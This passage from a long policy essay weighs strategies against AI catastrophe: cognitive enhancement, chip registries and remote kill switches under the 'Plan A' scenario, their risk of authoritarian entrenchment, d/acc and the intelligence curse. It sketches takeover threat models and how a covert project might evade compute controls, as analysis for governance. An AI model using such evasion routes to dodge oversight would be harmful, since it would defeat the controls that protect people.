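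If both kinds of research sped up equally, whichever was ahead would still finish first, only sooner, and Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment is behind. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a shutdown must come first. But a shutdown enforced through chips and data centres would barely affect Blue research, and enhanced people would be good at that research.

### Able people who are not wise

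The next items on the list are about character. If many people disapprove of amplification at first, its earliest users will tend to be those who ignore disapproval. Governments that defy international pressure against it may also defy limits on AI. Parents who choose it early may be unusually confident in technology and hostile to rules, and may raise their children to share those attitudes. Persecution could make enhanced people less willing to cooperate with everyone else, and always being smarter than the people around them could make them stop listening to advice.

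None of this is evidence about actual users, and it depends on how controversial the technology is. When a treatment becomes routine, its users look more like everybody else. But Benson-Tilsen also has a concern that doesn't depend on who goes first. Societies have learned to raise, persuade and punish people of roughly the usual abilities, and they might be much worse at noticing when somebody far more intelligent is lying or wrong. This leads to his reply to the reversal test, which is that the present level of intelligence may be the best one for now because our institutions are adapted to it and a fast change would disrupt them.

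A large early cohort might also form a close community. Its members could share the same mistakes about AI and fail to correct one another, while the public trusted them too much because of their obvious ability. Even without a plot, they might then persuade society to let them build AGI. The team that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine would be especially prone to this, because its members would be selected and would work together.

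Benson-Tilsen's most general worry is that a programme will raise whatever it can measure, and IQ is easier to measure than wisdom. He gives the analogy of a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The result would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control.

A commenter on the post offered some evidence for this worry. The commenter assumed an IQ of 145 for the sake of argument, which about 11 million people would exceed, and almost none of them are doing anything about the risk from AI. Ten years ago they might never have thought about AI, but that no longer explains their inaction. The commenter concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them. If so, amplification might create harder strategic problems without producing people who could handle them.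 The 11 million figure is unreliable because it came from a chatbot, and later attempts gave totals from 1 million to 7.5 million.

Benson-Tilsen replied that strategic competence probably requires both high intelligence and other traits that nobody has yet identified. In his view, more intelligence still helps people who have those traits a lot, but people who lack them would need a large increase to make up for even part of what is missing. He took the objection as a reason to work on those traits too, including through better parenting and a healthier intellectual culture.

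The commenter's evidence is weaker than it looks, because few people at any level of intelligence work on AI risk. The useful comparison is between the share of very intelligent people who do and the share of everyone else. If one in 10,000 very intelligent people worked on it and one in a million other people did, intelligence would matter a great deal, even though almost all very intelligent people did nothing. Some very intelligent people have also considered the risk and think it is small. The objection does count against Benson-Tilsen's hope that smarter AI developers would become frightened of their work, because many of today's developers are already very intelligent and continue to do it.

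### Equal rights between unequal people

People without amplification might lose their rights even if everyone who had it meant well. *Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes at length a 2009 chapter in which the philosopher Daniel Wikler makes this argument. He compares them to people with mild intellectual disabilities, some of whom manage well on a farm but are out of their depth in a city, because the majority has arranged city life to suit itself. City life is dangerous for anyone who can't follow it, so humane governments take away some of these people's rights to protect them, for instance by putting someone else in charge of their affairs.

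Wikler asks what would happen if enhanced people arranged society in the same way. Contracts and medical decisions might become too complicated for people who now manage them without help. Wikler concludes that the enhanced would be entitled to take over those people's affairs, for their own good, if we are entitled to do this now to people who can't manage theirs. Hanson considers this a good test for paternalists, who must ask whether they would accept the same treatment from people more capable than themselves.

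*Protecting civil liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) defends unenhanced people on classical liberal grounds. Liberalism permits competent people to restrict the liberty of those who aren't competent, but on this view people of ordinary ability keep their civil liberties however clever others become. That protection depends on a fixed standard of competence, but Wikler argues that the standard rises as life gets more complicated. A better safeguard might be to keep the most important institutions simple enough for everyone to use. Enhanced people would have to accept some inconvenience, and they would need a reason to do so.

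Enhancement also raises a question beyond civil rights about moral status, or how much a being's interests and claims count in themselves. Allen Buchanan, in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), doubts that enhancement could produce a status higher than that of persons. He defends the assumption that everyone with the traits that make someone a person has equal status, even if some have more of those traits. Some philosophers reply that we may be unable to conceive of a status above our own, just as a being without personhood couldn't understand what it was missing.

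Buchanan's position seems to hold for the changes that anyone has seriously proposed. People already differ in IQ by far more than 50 points, and nobody thinks Einstein's pain mattered more than his neighbour's. The practical danger is that enhanced people might still believe they have a higher status, as aristocrats did without any biological advantage.

Ordinary people could also gain from living beside enhanced people. Buchanan expects enhancement to raise productivity, and *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* lists the benefits he predicts for everyone else, such as lower prices, faster science and help against pandemics. Ordinary people could then be better off while having less and less say, as in the milder outcome of gradual disempowerment.

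### Compulsion and implants

A government could also force amplification on people. Benson-Tilsen suggests that such a regime might then force its enhanced citizens into AI research. Rival governments might hurry their own AI projects in response, to avoid being overtaken. A child enhanced on a state's orders would be in a particularly weak position, because the state would have chosen both the child's abilities and their purpose.

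Brain implants add a more direct means of control. Dictators have always had to guess what people think and rely on informers and on officers who might hesitate to carry out an order. An implant that could read intentions would let a government find dissenters before they had spoken to anyone. If it could also alter moods or impulses, the government could remove the wish to resist. A ruler who could detect or prevent disobedience among soldiers and police might never lose power, which is one way lock-in could happen with humans still in charge.

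Present devices can't do this, because they reach only a tiny part of the brain. A government that wants to watch its citizens can also already use phones and cameras, which require no surgery. The danger would grow as implants gained more connections and the ability to send signals into the brain as well as out of it, the same features that make them useful for amplification. An implant that somebody needs for work also gives its supplier bargaining power, because the supplier could threaten to switch it off.

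One proposed protection is a right to cognitive liberty. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* describes this as the freedom both to alter one's mind with neurotechnology and to refuse to. The right would help against an employer or a manufacturer in a country with working courts, but it would do little against a government that had already stopped obeying its courts. The freedom to refuse would also protect people less once most jobs required an implant.

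### What wide access would change

Many people fear that an enhanced elite will control and exploit everyone else, and the usual proposed remedy is equal access. *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation* recommends it in a discussion of Chile's law on rights over the brain. Equal access would weaken several of these dangers. Enhanced people would be less likely to form a separate class, as Benson-Tilsen hopes, and rule-breakers would be less overrepresented among them. A closed cohort would find it harder to pass off its shared mistakes as superior judgement if equally able people outside it disagreed.

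These benefits would arrive late. Benson-Tilsen himself expects equal access only after an expensive first stage of development. With methods that act on embryos, a ten-year delay in access would give the first cohort a ten-year head start that nobody could undo. Open access also doesn't guarantee wide use, since many people may not want the technology.

Wide access makes Persson and Savulescu's problem worse. In the invented example, doubling the number of people able to destroy the world from one million to two million raises the yearly risk from 63% to 86%. Wide access would also put more people to work on Blue research, where rules have the least effect. A restricted programme for adults could turn away applicants who seemed malicious or reckless, but whoever selected them would gain considerable power.

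The danger Wikler describes also grows as more people are enhanced. A large enhanced majority can rearrange a whole society around its own abilities, perhaps without noticing, while a small minority can't easily do so unless it already holds the important offices. Parents with religious or moral objections to amplification might then see their children treated as incompetent, and feel obliged to use it even if no law required it.

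Who can change what an implant does matters more than how many people have one. If a single company or ministry controlled the software, giving everybody an implant would expose them all equally to any changes it made.

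## Control of AI chips as a safeguard, and the fear of authoritarian rule

Controlling AI chips lets some people see who is building advanced AI and stop them, without making anyone more intelligent. That could prevent an AI takeover, but it could also help whoever controls the chips rule everyone else. Supporters of strict control compare it to regulating medicines or uranium, while opponents think it would require powers that no free society should create.

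### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them easily once they are published. For example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. The chips that provide compute are physical objects, and four of their properties make them easier to regulate.

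Large collections of chips are detectable. In 2023 Amazon's cloud division announced a supercomputer with 20,000 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. Each system of eight draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the machine would need more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A facility like that needs permits, a grid connection and a very large building, though a determined government might hide one underground. Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds one can keep other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it.

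The capacity of AI chips can also be measured. An H100 can perform up to about 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that training achieves roughly 30% of that. At this rate, 20,000 H100s would take about 195 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has can therefore work out the largest model it could have trained.

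Lastly, the supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. When Sastry and colleagues wrote their paper, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI processors. A new competitor would need years and billions of dollars to replace any of these companies.

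The main reason for acting on the hardware before training begins is that regulators would struggle to police a model's use after it is finished, which is how they handle most products. Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, and thieves can steal the model or its developer can publish it. After that, nobody can reliably find all the copies.

Chip controls miss anything that needs little compute. AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than a hundredth of the computation used for the chatbot model GPT-4. Researchers with $200 and a single processor removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Controls also would not affect Benson-Tilsen's Blue research until someone tried to use its ideas at scale.

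### How a strict regime would work

The most detailed recent proposal is Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Because the two governments don't trust each other, the plan has to work even if both are trying to cheat. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

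The regime would begin by registering chips. Factories would register with their government, admit inspectors and sell only to licensed customers, who would need permission to resell. Sastry and colleagues suggest giving each chip a unique identifier and recording every transfer in an international registry, so that auditors could notice missing chips. For chips already in use, investigators would start with the giant data centres and trace the rest through sales records. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5% of these chips.

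Owners would then move their chips into licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could enter. Each centre would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and prove that it was running the code it claimed. Some of the evidence already exists. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they know how much computation each customer buys. Internet traffic can also help distinguish serving a chatbot, which produces constant traffic, from training, which mostly reads data stored on site. More ambitious schemes would have the chip keep a tamper-resistant log for inspectors to check.

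Enforcement could be built into the hardware. One design in Sastry and colleagues gives each chip a digital licence that a regulator must renew periodically, and the chip slows or stops when the licence expires. Another limits how fast a chip can communicate with chips outside an approved group, so that nobody can assemble the chips into a large cluster. Plan A aims to eventually let either Washington or Beijing halt the chips in any licensed data centre at any time.

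The missing 1.5% of chips matters less than one might expect because training on so few would be slow. A training run that would take all of a country's chips a month would take 1.5% of them about five and a half years. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage, which is why Plan A aims to finish its alignment work within a decade or two. The estimate has to allow for better algorithms, which would shorten the time needed.

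Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, put the initial cost of the verification hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars. The hardware would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre, a small expense for companies that spend tens of billions on them. The serious objections concern what governments would do with the hardware.

### Ordinary regulation or a surveillance state?

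*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* disputes the idea that slowing AI has no downside except delaying its benefits. Its author is a specialist in AI computing who had a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. The author argues that the downsides depend on the method, and that control of the world's compute would give great power to whoever ran it. Political leaders could use this power to entrench themselves, especially while many democracies are weakening. The author thinks this risk is probably much larger than the risk that the controls are meant to reduce.

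The essay also objects that AI chips are general-purpose and have many legitimate uses. The author sees no way to control them as strictly as some people propose without intruding on everyone's privacy, but accepts some export controls and "know your customer" rules, which require sellers to check who their buyers are.

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Alexander replies to similar attacks on Plan A. He compares its rules with US rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories register and admit inspectors, pharmacies must show that thieves can't easily break in, and most people never notice. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. He roughly guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory burden among US industries to about the 95th. The chip expert he consulted expected a bigger jump, from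 the 20th to the 95th.

The comparison is less reassuring than it looks. He says pharmacies enter each sale of these drugs in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, which is surveillance of individual patients. Plan A has no such register of consumers. He also admits that banning cocaine led to no-knock raids and drug cartels. Chips are probably different because people can grow and process coca in secret, but nobody can make advanced chips in a small hidden workshop. His argument therefore depends on the dangerous hardware remaining rare and hard to make.

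Controlling AI chips is currently enough to control the training of frontier models, without inspecting laptops. An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, and linking many weaker chips together is slow. Even with AI chips, the largest training run spread over separate locations has reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would require linking 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could do unnoticed.

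But the number of consumer devices will grow, and their chips will improve. If production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level, the plan would either cap it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. Alexander expects this to happen in the mid-2030s if production grows at ordinary rates. Graphics and AI training both consist largely of multiplying and adding numbers, so a redesigned chip would have to be bad at some kinds of arithmetic or somehow detect what its owner was doing. Weaker arithmetic would be a nuisance, but detecting what owners do would be much closer to the intrusion that critics fear.

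Better algorithms make this worse. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, a model that once needed 5 to 10% of the world's consumer devices would need less than a third of one percent after five years. Plan A would only partly slow the spread of better algorithms, because it requires companies to publish their research. Alexander concedes that once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, no agreement of this kind can work, and that preventing such training entirely might take authoritarian measures.

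The two sides are therefore partly talking about different periods. With 2026 hardware, Alexander seems right that a government could control frontier training by regulating a few companies. If dangerous training became possible on ordinary computers, the essay's warning would fully apply. A limited regime needs an end date that its managers will respect, but they would face the strongest pressure to extend the regime just when regulating a few companies stopped working.

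### Who would hold the switch?

Most of Alexander's reply concerns surveillance, but a government could entrench itself without monitoring people's computers. If it licensed every large data centre, it could refuse licences to companies that support the opposition without breaking any promise to its treaty partner. Chinese auditors in an American data centre would be looking for forbidden training runs, and would have no reason to care which American company had lost its licence.

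Plan A does have features meant to prevent this. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the results, so there would be no single global regulator. Congress would share control over the pace of AI with the president. Companies would publish their algorithms, so that any firm with enough compute could build a comparable system. Plan A predicts that this would produce about ten AI companies by 2035, spread over three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's compute.

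Alexander is less confident than they are. A less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power without those that spread it. The parts that concentrate power include a ban on training new open-weight models after 2030. He doubts that companies would still be giving away models that cost billions by then, but the ban would remove the one kind of AI that people can run without anyone's continuing permission. The open algorithms that replace it would help only those with a licensed data centre.

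Countries outside the deal would have even less protection. They would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of its profits. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and says including them isn't strictly necessary. They would rely on chips that two foreign governments might be able to switch off, so Leicht's advice that such countries keep something the leaders need would matter even more.

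Plan A's defenders answer that the alternative is worse, because without the plan they expect one company or government to win the race and gain far more power than a regulator would have. In a discussion of *ai 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender argues that surveillance would also be worse under the less cooperative plans, because fewer companies and countries would have leading AI and the public would see less of what they did. This is a good argument if superintelligence is near, but if progress stalls, Plan A would concentrate power for no benefit.

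Alexander answers that nobody would adopt the plan until the danger was obvious, perhaps in 2028 or 2029. Waiting lowers the chance of accepting the plan's drawbacks for no benefit. But governments would then create these powers during an emergency, when legislatures and courts tend to give leaders what they ask for. The provisions that limit how a government uses these powers would need drafting well before then.

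### How far chips resemble uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare training AI on chips with enriching uranium. Both are slow, expensive industrial processes that can produce something useful or something dangerous, and outsiders can measure the capacity of the facilities. Nuclear inspectors track where uranium is and estimate a country's "breakout time", how long it would need to enrich enough for one bomb. A chip registry would support similar estimates of how soon a country could train a forbidden model.

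AI chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, because some steps in making them depend on a single manufacturer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, oversees equipment that also has peaceful uses, and each item on its list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Sastry and colleagues give nuclear export controls some credit for the absence of nuclear terrorism since the bomb was invented, although North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

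The *Draconian measures* essay finds a more important difference between uranium and AI chips in what inspectors have to watch. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Once inspectors know that a power station is burning its fuel, they can ignore everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips do the general-purpose work themselves, so controlling what they do means controlling their users.

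The analogy partly holds if the data centre is treated as the power station. People who use a chatbot don't need their own AI chip, and AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022. Inspectors could watch a few hundred buildings and leave everyone else alone. But while a power station produces the same electricity whatever its customers do with it, a data centre runs its customers' computations, so inspectors may have to learn something about those computations to tell a forbidden training run from a harmless one.

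A simple limit on the amount of computation avoids this problem, since inspectors can measure how much a customer uses without seeing what it is. But the limit would block large, harmless projects and miss small, dangerous ones. Finer rules would require inspectors to verify the purpose of a computation without seeing its contents. Sastry and colleagues hope that cryptography could reduce the result of an inspection to a single yes or no. The essay's author spent months looking for a way to identify only the dangerous uses and concluded that there probably isn't one. Alexander expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to need another one or two years of work, so the dispute was still unresolved as of mid-2026.

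Sastry and colleagues also point out weaknesses in their own analogy. Chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them the way they detect uranium. And someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain the uranium, whereas someone who steals a trained model can skip the training. The nuclear precedent therefore supports counting chips and inspecting large sites, but it gives much less reason to think that governments can police the purpose of each computation or contain a model once someone has copied it.

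### Chips and magnets as leverage

Governments already use chip controls, mostly against one another. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term "weaponized interdependence" for coercing other states through the networks that connect economies. Many of these networks run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can gather information about everyone who uses it and can cut users off. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

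Their best-known example is SWIFT, a Belgian messaging service through which banks arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. A strict chip regime would deliberately create both effects, since the registry would show who has how much compute and the remote switch could take it away.

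The 2025 trade conflict showed how quickly such controls become bargaining tools. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced large tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made with them. Rare earths are metals used in motors, weapons and electronics, and China refines most of the world's supply. In May a shortage of magnets forced Ford to close a Chicago factory for a week.

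On 9 April, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier American limits. In July the administration said it would allow the sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained that the chips had become part of the trade deal over magnets.

China announced much broader controls on 9 October. Foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value, and it would judge applications for use in advanced chips case by case. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. After he met President Xi Jinping on 30 October, China suspended the new rules for a year but kept its April licensing system. The United States suspended a September rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted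 firms.

On 8 December Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The detailed conditions followed in January 2026, and according to Alexander they require chipmakers to identify their customers, certify those customers' physical security and have an independent laboratory test the chips' performance. He notes that the people who call Plan A dystopian didn't object. But the conditions cover sales of certain chips to China, so the lack of objection is weak evidence that people would accept similar rules on every large data centre at home.

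These events show that chokepoints provide bargaining power and that both countries have them. Each backed down when the other could do it serious harm. But the H20 case is a bad precedent for anyone who wants chip controls as a safeguard against AI. The US government had justified limits on chip sales as a matter of national security, then relaxed the limit on the H20 in exchange for magnets. It might trade away a limit meant to prevent an AI takeover in the same way.

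Selling AI can also give a country leverage over its buyers. *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* predicts that American negotiators will press other countries to buy American AI systems, just as they press them to buy soybeans and aircraft. A country that agrees may get useful technology, but the United States can then cut it off more easily.

IFP, an American think tank, wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to give the United States "more time and leverage" to manage the risks of AI that automates AI research. The time could be valuable if the government used it to work on safety. But denying China chips also gives it a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American involvement. Sastry and colleagues warn that this could eventually leave two separate supply chains that depend less on each other, making it harder to govern AI through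 compute. Denying China chips would then have eliminated the chokepoint that a later safety agreement needed.

Plan A would replace chip denial with a shared regime, but the United States and China would still have to agree on who stays ahead. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that better verification can't settle this. Washington would probably reject terms that let Chinese companies catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. The defender of Plan A in the earlier discussion replies that the country falling behind has more reason to want a deal. That explains why China might sign in 2028, but the leading country would still need its own reason, such as fear of losing control of its AI.

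### Guardrails and the objections they meet

Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call chip control a "double-edged sword" in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the 2024 report by four of its authors. They say that some things are better left ungoverned, and they warn that several of the report's authors work at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI. The report recommends five guardrails.

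The most useful limit on chip controls is to exclude small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI. This largely answers the complaint that controls would intrude on everyone. Reaching the threshold in the 2023 executive order would have taken at least $100 million of rented computing, more than any ordinary user, university laboratory or start-up was spending. This answer will weaken if gaming chips become good enough for frontier training, and Sastry and colleagues say governments may then need to rely more on other tools.

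Their next guardrail, privacy-preserving technology, addresses both surveillance and leaks. A regulator that knew every laboratory's training plans would be a prime target for spies, and leaks from it could spread the dangerous methods it was supposed to contain. Nuclear inspectors have a partial solution in "information barriers", devices that confirm a warhead matches its description without revealing its design. Governments can already limit the data they collect on chips, for example by checking only the direct buyers of very large amounts of compute. Verifying what those buyers do with it would require the tools whose feasibility is disputed.

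Sastry and colleagues would also use advance controls only for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. This is their answer to the economic objection that requiring permission slows down a productive industry. Courts can award damages when a chatbot gives bad financial advice, but damages can't make up for a catastrophe that kills millions. The test is open to dispute, since a government can describe almost any technology as a threat to national security.

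They want regulators to review their thresholds at least once a year, because a threshold that covers only the largest models today may soon cover ordinary ones. Reviews would help with outdated rules but do little about entrenchment, because reviewers can tighten controls as well as loosen them. A law that expires unless the legislature renews it would protect better against entrenchment, since officials would have to win a vote to keep their powers.

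Legal safeguards are the main answer to entrenchment. Sastry and colleagues propose legislation to limit which controls a regulator can use and what information it can demand, along with judicial review, inspectors general, whistleblower protection and public reports. These safeguards could stop an ordinary government from punishing a company for its politics. They would do much less against the leader the *Draconian measures* essay describes, who has already weakened the courts.

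None of the five guardrails prevents a state from using the controls as leverage over foreigners, though a more speculative proposal in the same report might. The chips would start a very large training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. No single government could then start such a run. But each party could also block everyone else's projects, and might demand trade concessions or political favours for its signature.

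## The case for spreading AI tools across institutions and the public

Supporters of spreading AI tools want many people and institutions to have good defences and capable AI of their own, so that no rogue system, terrorist or ambitious ruler could overcome them all. Controlling chips protects people by giving someone the power to stop dangerous projects, and this approach tries to protect them without that power.

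### Defences that need no central authority

The best-known version is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responded to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin agreed that delaying technology does great harm. But he argued that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that people pursuing profit won't automatically choose those technologies.

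Buterin wanted to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, provided they don't depend on a central authority. He complained that too many plans to save the world give a small group extreme and secret power and hope that the group uses it well. In online polls, he had asked whether people would prefer a monopoly or a ten-year delay if a technology were too dangerous for general use. They overwhelmingly chose the delay, whichever of three monopolists he suggested, though the people who answer his polls are hardly a random sample. d/acc is an attempt to avoid both the monopoly and the delay.

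Buterin's political argument is that free government survives more easily where defence is easy. Switzerland leaves much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he thinks this is possible partly because mountains make the country hard to invade. Plenty of mountainous countries have been neither free nor peaceful, so terrain is only part of the explanation. Still, it makes sense that people who can protect themselves have less reason to submit to a strong protector.

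Buterin's examples include infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, such as the Starlink satellite service that kept Ukraine online during the war. In computer security, he favours zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving one fact without revealing others. A person could use one to prove that she is a citizen without revealing her identity. As a defence against misinformation, he praises Community Notes, a system on Twitter (now X) that favours corrections approved by users from across the political spectrum.

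The most detailed example in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) is an imagined pandemic in 2042. A day after scientists sequence the virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Within weeks, any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. Most people do nothing special, because their buildings already filter the air. About 60% wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if infected, and the outbreak is over in two months.

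Partial cooperation could be enough to stop an outbreak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each infected person would normally infect three others, and air filters prevent half of those infections, leaving 1.5. The outbreak will then shrink if masks and staying at home prevent a little over a third of the remainder, and no government has to force anyone to do either.

Paying for such defences is harder. Buterin wants them to be open-source, so that anyone can check them and no owner can withhold them, but it is difficult to make money from something anyone can copy. He admits that the leading projects in most of these fields, including vaccines, are proprietary. He hopes to fund open projects through new voting schemes, though earlier versions tended to become popularity contests or to favour well-connected people. Building such defences has attracted some commercial interest, and 80,000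 Hours reported that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First had launched a programme for it.

Buterin was most persuaded by the criticism that all this would take too long. Some AI safety researchers expected AGI within three years and superintelligence three years after that. So in his 2025 essay he added ways to slow dangerous work. He would begin with legal liability for people who use AI, and probably for companies that build or offer it. He would also consider making the owners of hijacked equipment liable if an AI used it to cause a catastrophe. A laboratory that might have to pay for such damage would have a good reason to secure its machines, without a regulator telling it how.

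If liability wasn't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Under one design, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. The same signatures would cover every device, so no government could exempt its own army. This matters to Buterin because he thinks that militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster and that ordinary safety laws would exempt them.

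Buterin opposes central authority, yet this proposal relies on a lot of it. Any one signatory could hold out for concessions, as with the signature scheme in Sastry and colleagues' report. But a signatory couldn't shut down one company and spare another, as a government could with Plan A's licences. Buterin considers the pause a stopgap. He expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now, so a pause helps only if people build better defences in the meantime.

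### The intelligence curse

Buterin writes mostly about how people could survive an attack. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) are more concerned with whether anyone powerful would still have a reason to look after ordinary people. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that a state able to tax AI companies instead of workers would gain little by spending on its people.

Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that afflicts many countries rich in oil or minerals. A common reply is that some jobs, such as teaching, are safe because people will always want a human to do them. They answer that parents may well go on wanting human teachers, but nobody powerful will have a reason to fund the schools.

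Drago and Laine's examples show how much oil states differ. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Both were very poor in the 1970s and then spent decades each under a single autocrat. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The comparison comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

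Norway did even better. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen, but the country already had a stable democracy and a capable civil service when it found oil.

So income from resources removes one reason to invest in people, but it doesn't doom them. Much then depends on whether they can still threaten or vote out their rulers. Drago and Laine think AI would weaken this protection too, because surveillance would expose rebels early and cheap drones could defeat them. Oil states also need some workers and officials, and they know the oil will run out. A state that lived off AI might have neither reason to keep its people productive. This account of the incentives seems right, although no state has yet lived off AI.

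Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If other countries' reliance on taxes from AI companies rose towards those levels, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold. Norway's example suggests that such a rise would be a sign of exposure to the curse rather than of harm from it.

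Their remedy has three parts: "avert, diffuse, democratize". First, they would protect the world against AI catastrophes, partly because fear of them leads people to call for central control. Second, they would spread AI that extends people's abilities instead of replacing them, and eventually give everyone AI aligned to them personally. Third, they would make institutions more responsive to ordinary people while people still have influence.

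Drago and Laine use a historical example to explain why they care so much about who holds a technology. Bronze weapons were effective, but bronze was scarce, so a small elite of warriors in chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm large infantry forces, and both power and wealth became less concentrated. They want AI to have a similar effect.

The comparison also shows a weakness in their plan, because an AI that can do a whole job doesn't need its owner the way an iron sword needed a soldier. Wide ownership of such AI might preserve people's incomes, but it wouldn't make those people needed again, and a government that doesn't need them could tax or confiscate what they own. Drago and Laine expect progress to be fairly gradual, with robotics holding it back, which would leave people working with AI more time to build wealth and influence. Drago has a stake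 in the debate because he co-founded Workshop Labs, whose privacy-preserving approach to AI he discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

### AI for institutions

Individuals with good AI would still need courts, legislatures and treaties. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes tools that could help institutions foresee dangers and agree on how to respond. For example, rival governments that both trusted an AI forecaster with a good record might agree more easily about what was coming. Negotiation software could search through far more possible deals than diplomats have time to discuss, using confidential information that neither side would show the other.

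AI could also help check that everyone is keeping to an agreement. Forethought imagines AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak what they saw. Similar systems might confirm that nobody was building a weapon, and do so without exposing everything else people were doing. This would be useful for chip controls, where the dispute is largely about whether inspectors can recognise a forbidden computation without reading all the others.

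Companies will probably build many of these tools eventually, so Forethought's case for working on them now depends on timing. When AI is improving quickly, a delay of a few months can mean that a defence arrives after the threat. A system that screens DNA orders for dangerous viruses is much more useful if laboratories install it before AI makes such viruses easy to design. Forethought recommends preparing specialised training data, setting aside compute and getting institutions ready to adopt the tools. Unlike a pause, this work can start without everybody's agreement. Forethought thinks perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on it.

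It also warns that some coordination tools could help "small cliques" gain and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could be used for extortion, because they would make threats more credible. These warnings are brief, but the problem could arise even with a tool that sounds entirely democratic.

### An audit tool and the ministry it audits

An imaginary legislature has a committee that audits a ministry. The ministry signs 40,000 contracts a year, and 400 of them (1%) are improper because officials have overpaid or hired their relatives. The committee's staff have time to examine about 1,200 contracts. If they choose at random, they will find about 12 of the improper ones.

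Now suppose the staff get an AI system that reads every contract, compares prices with similar purchases and checks who owns each supplier. It flags 90% of the improper contracts and 2% of the proper ones, which gives 360 correct flags and 792 false alarms. The staff have time to check all 1,152, so they find thirty times as many improper contracts as before.

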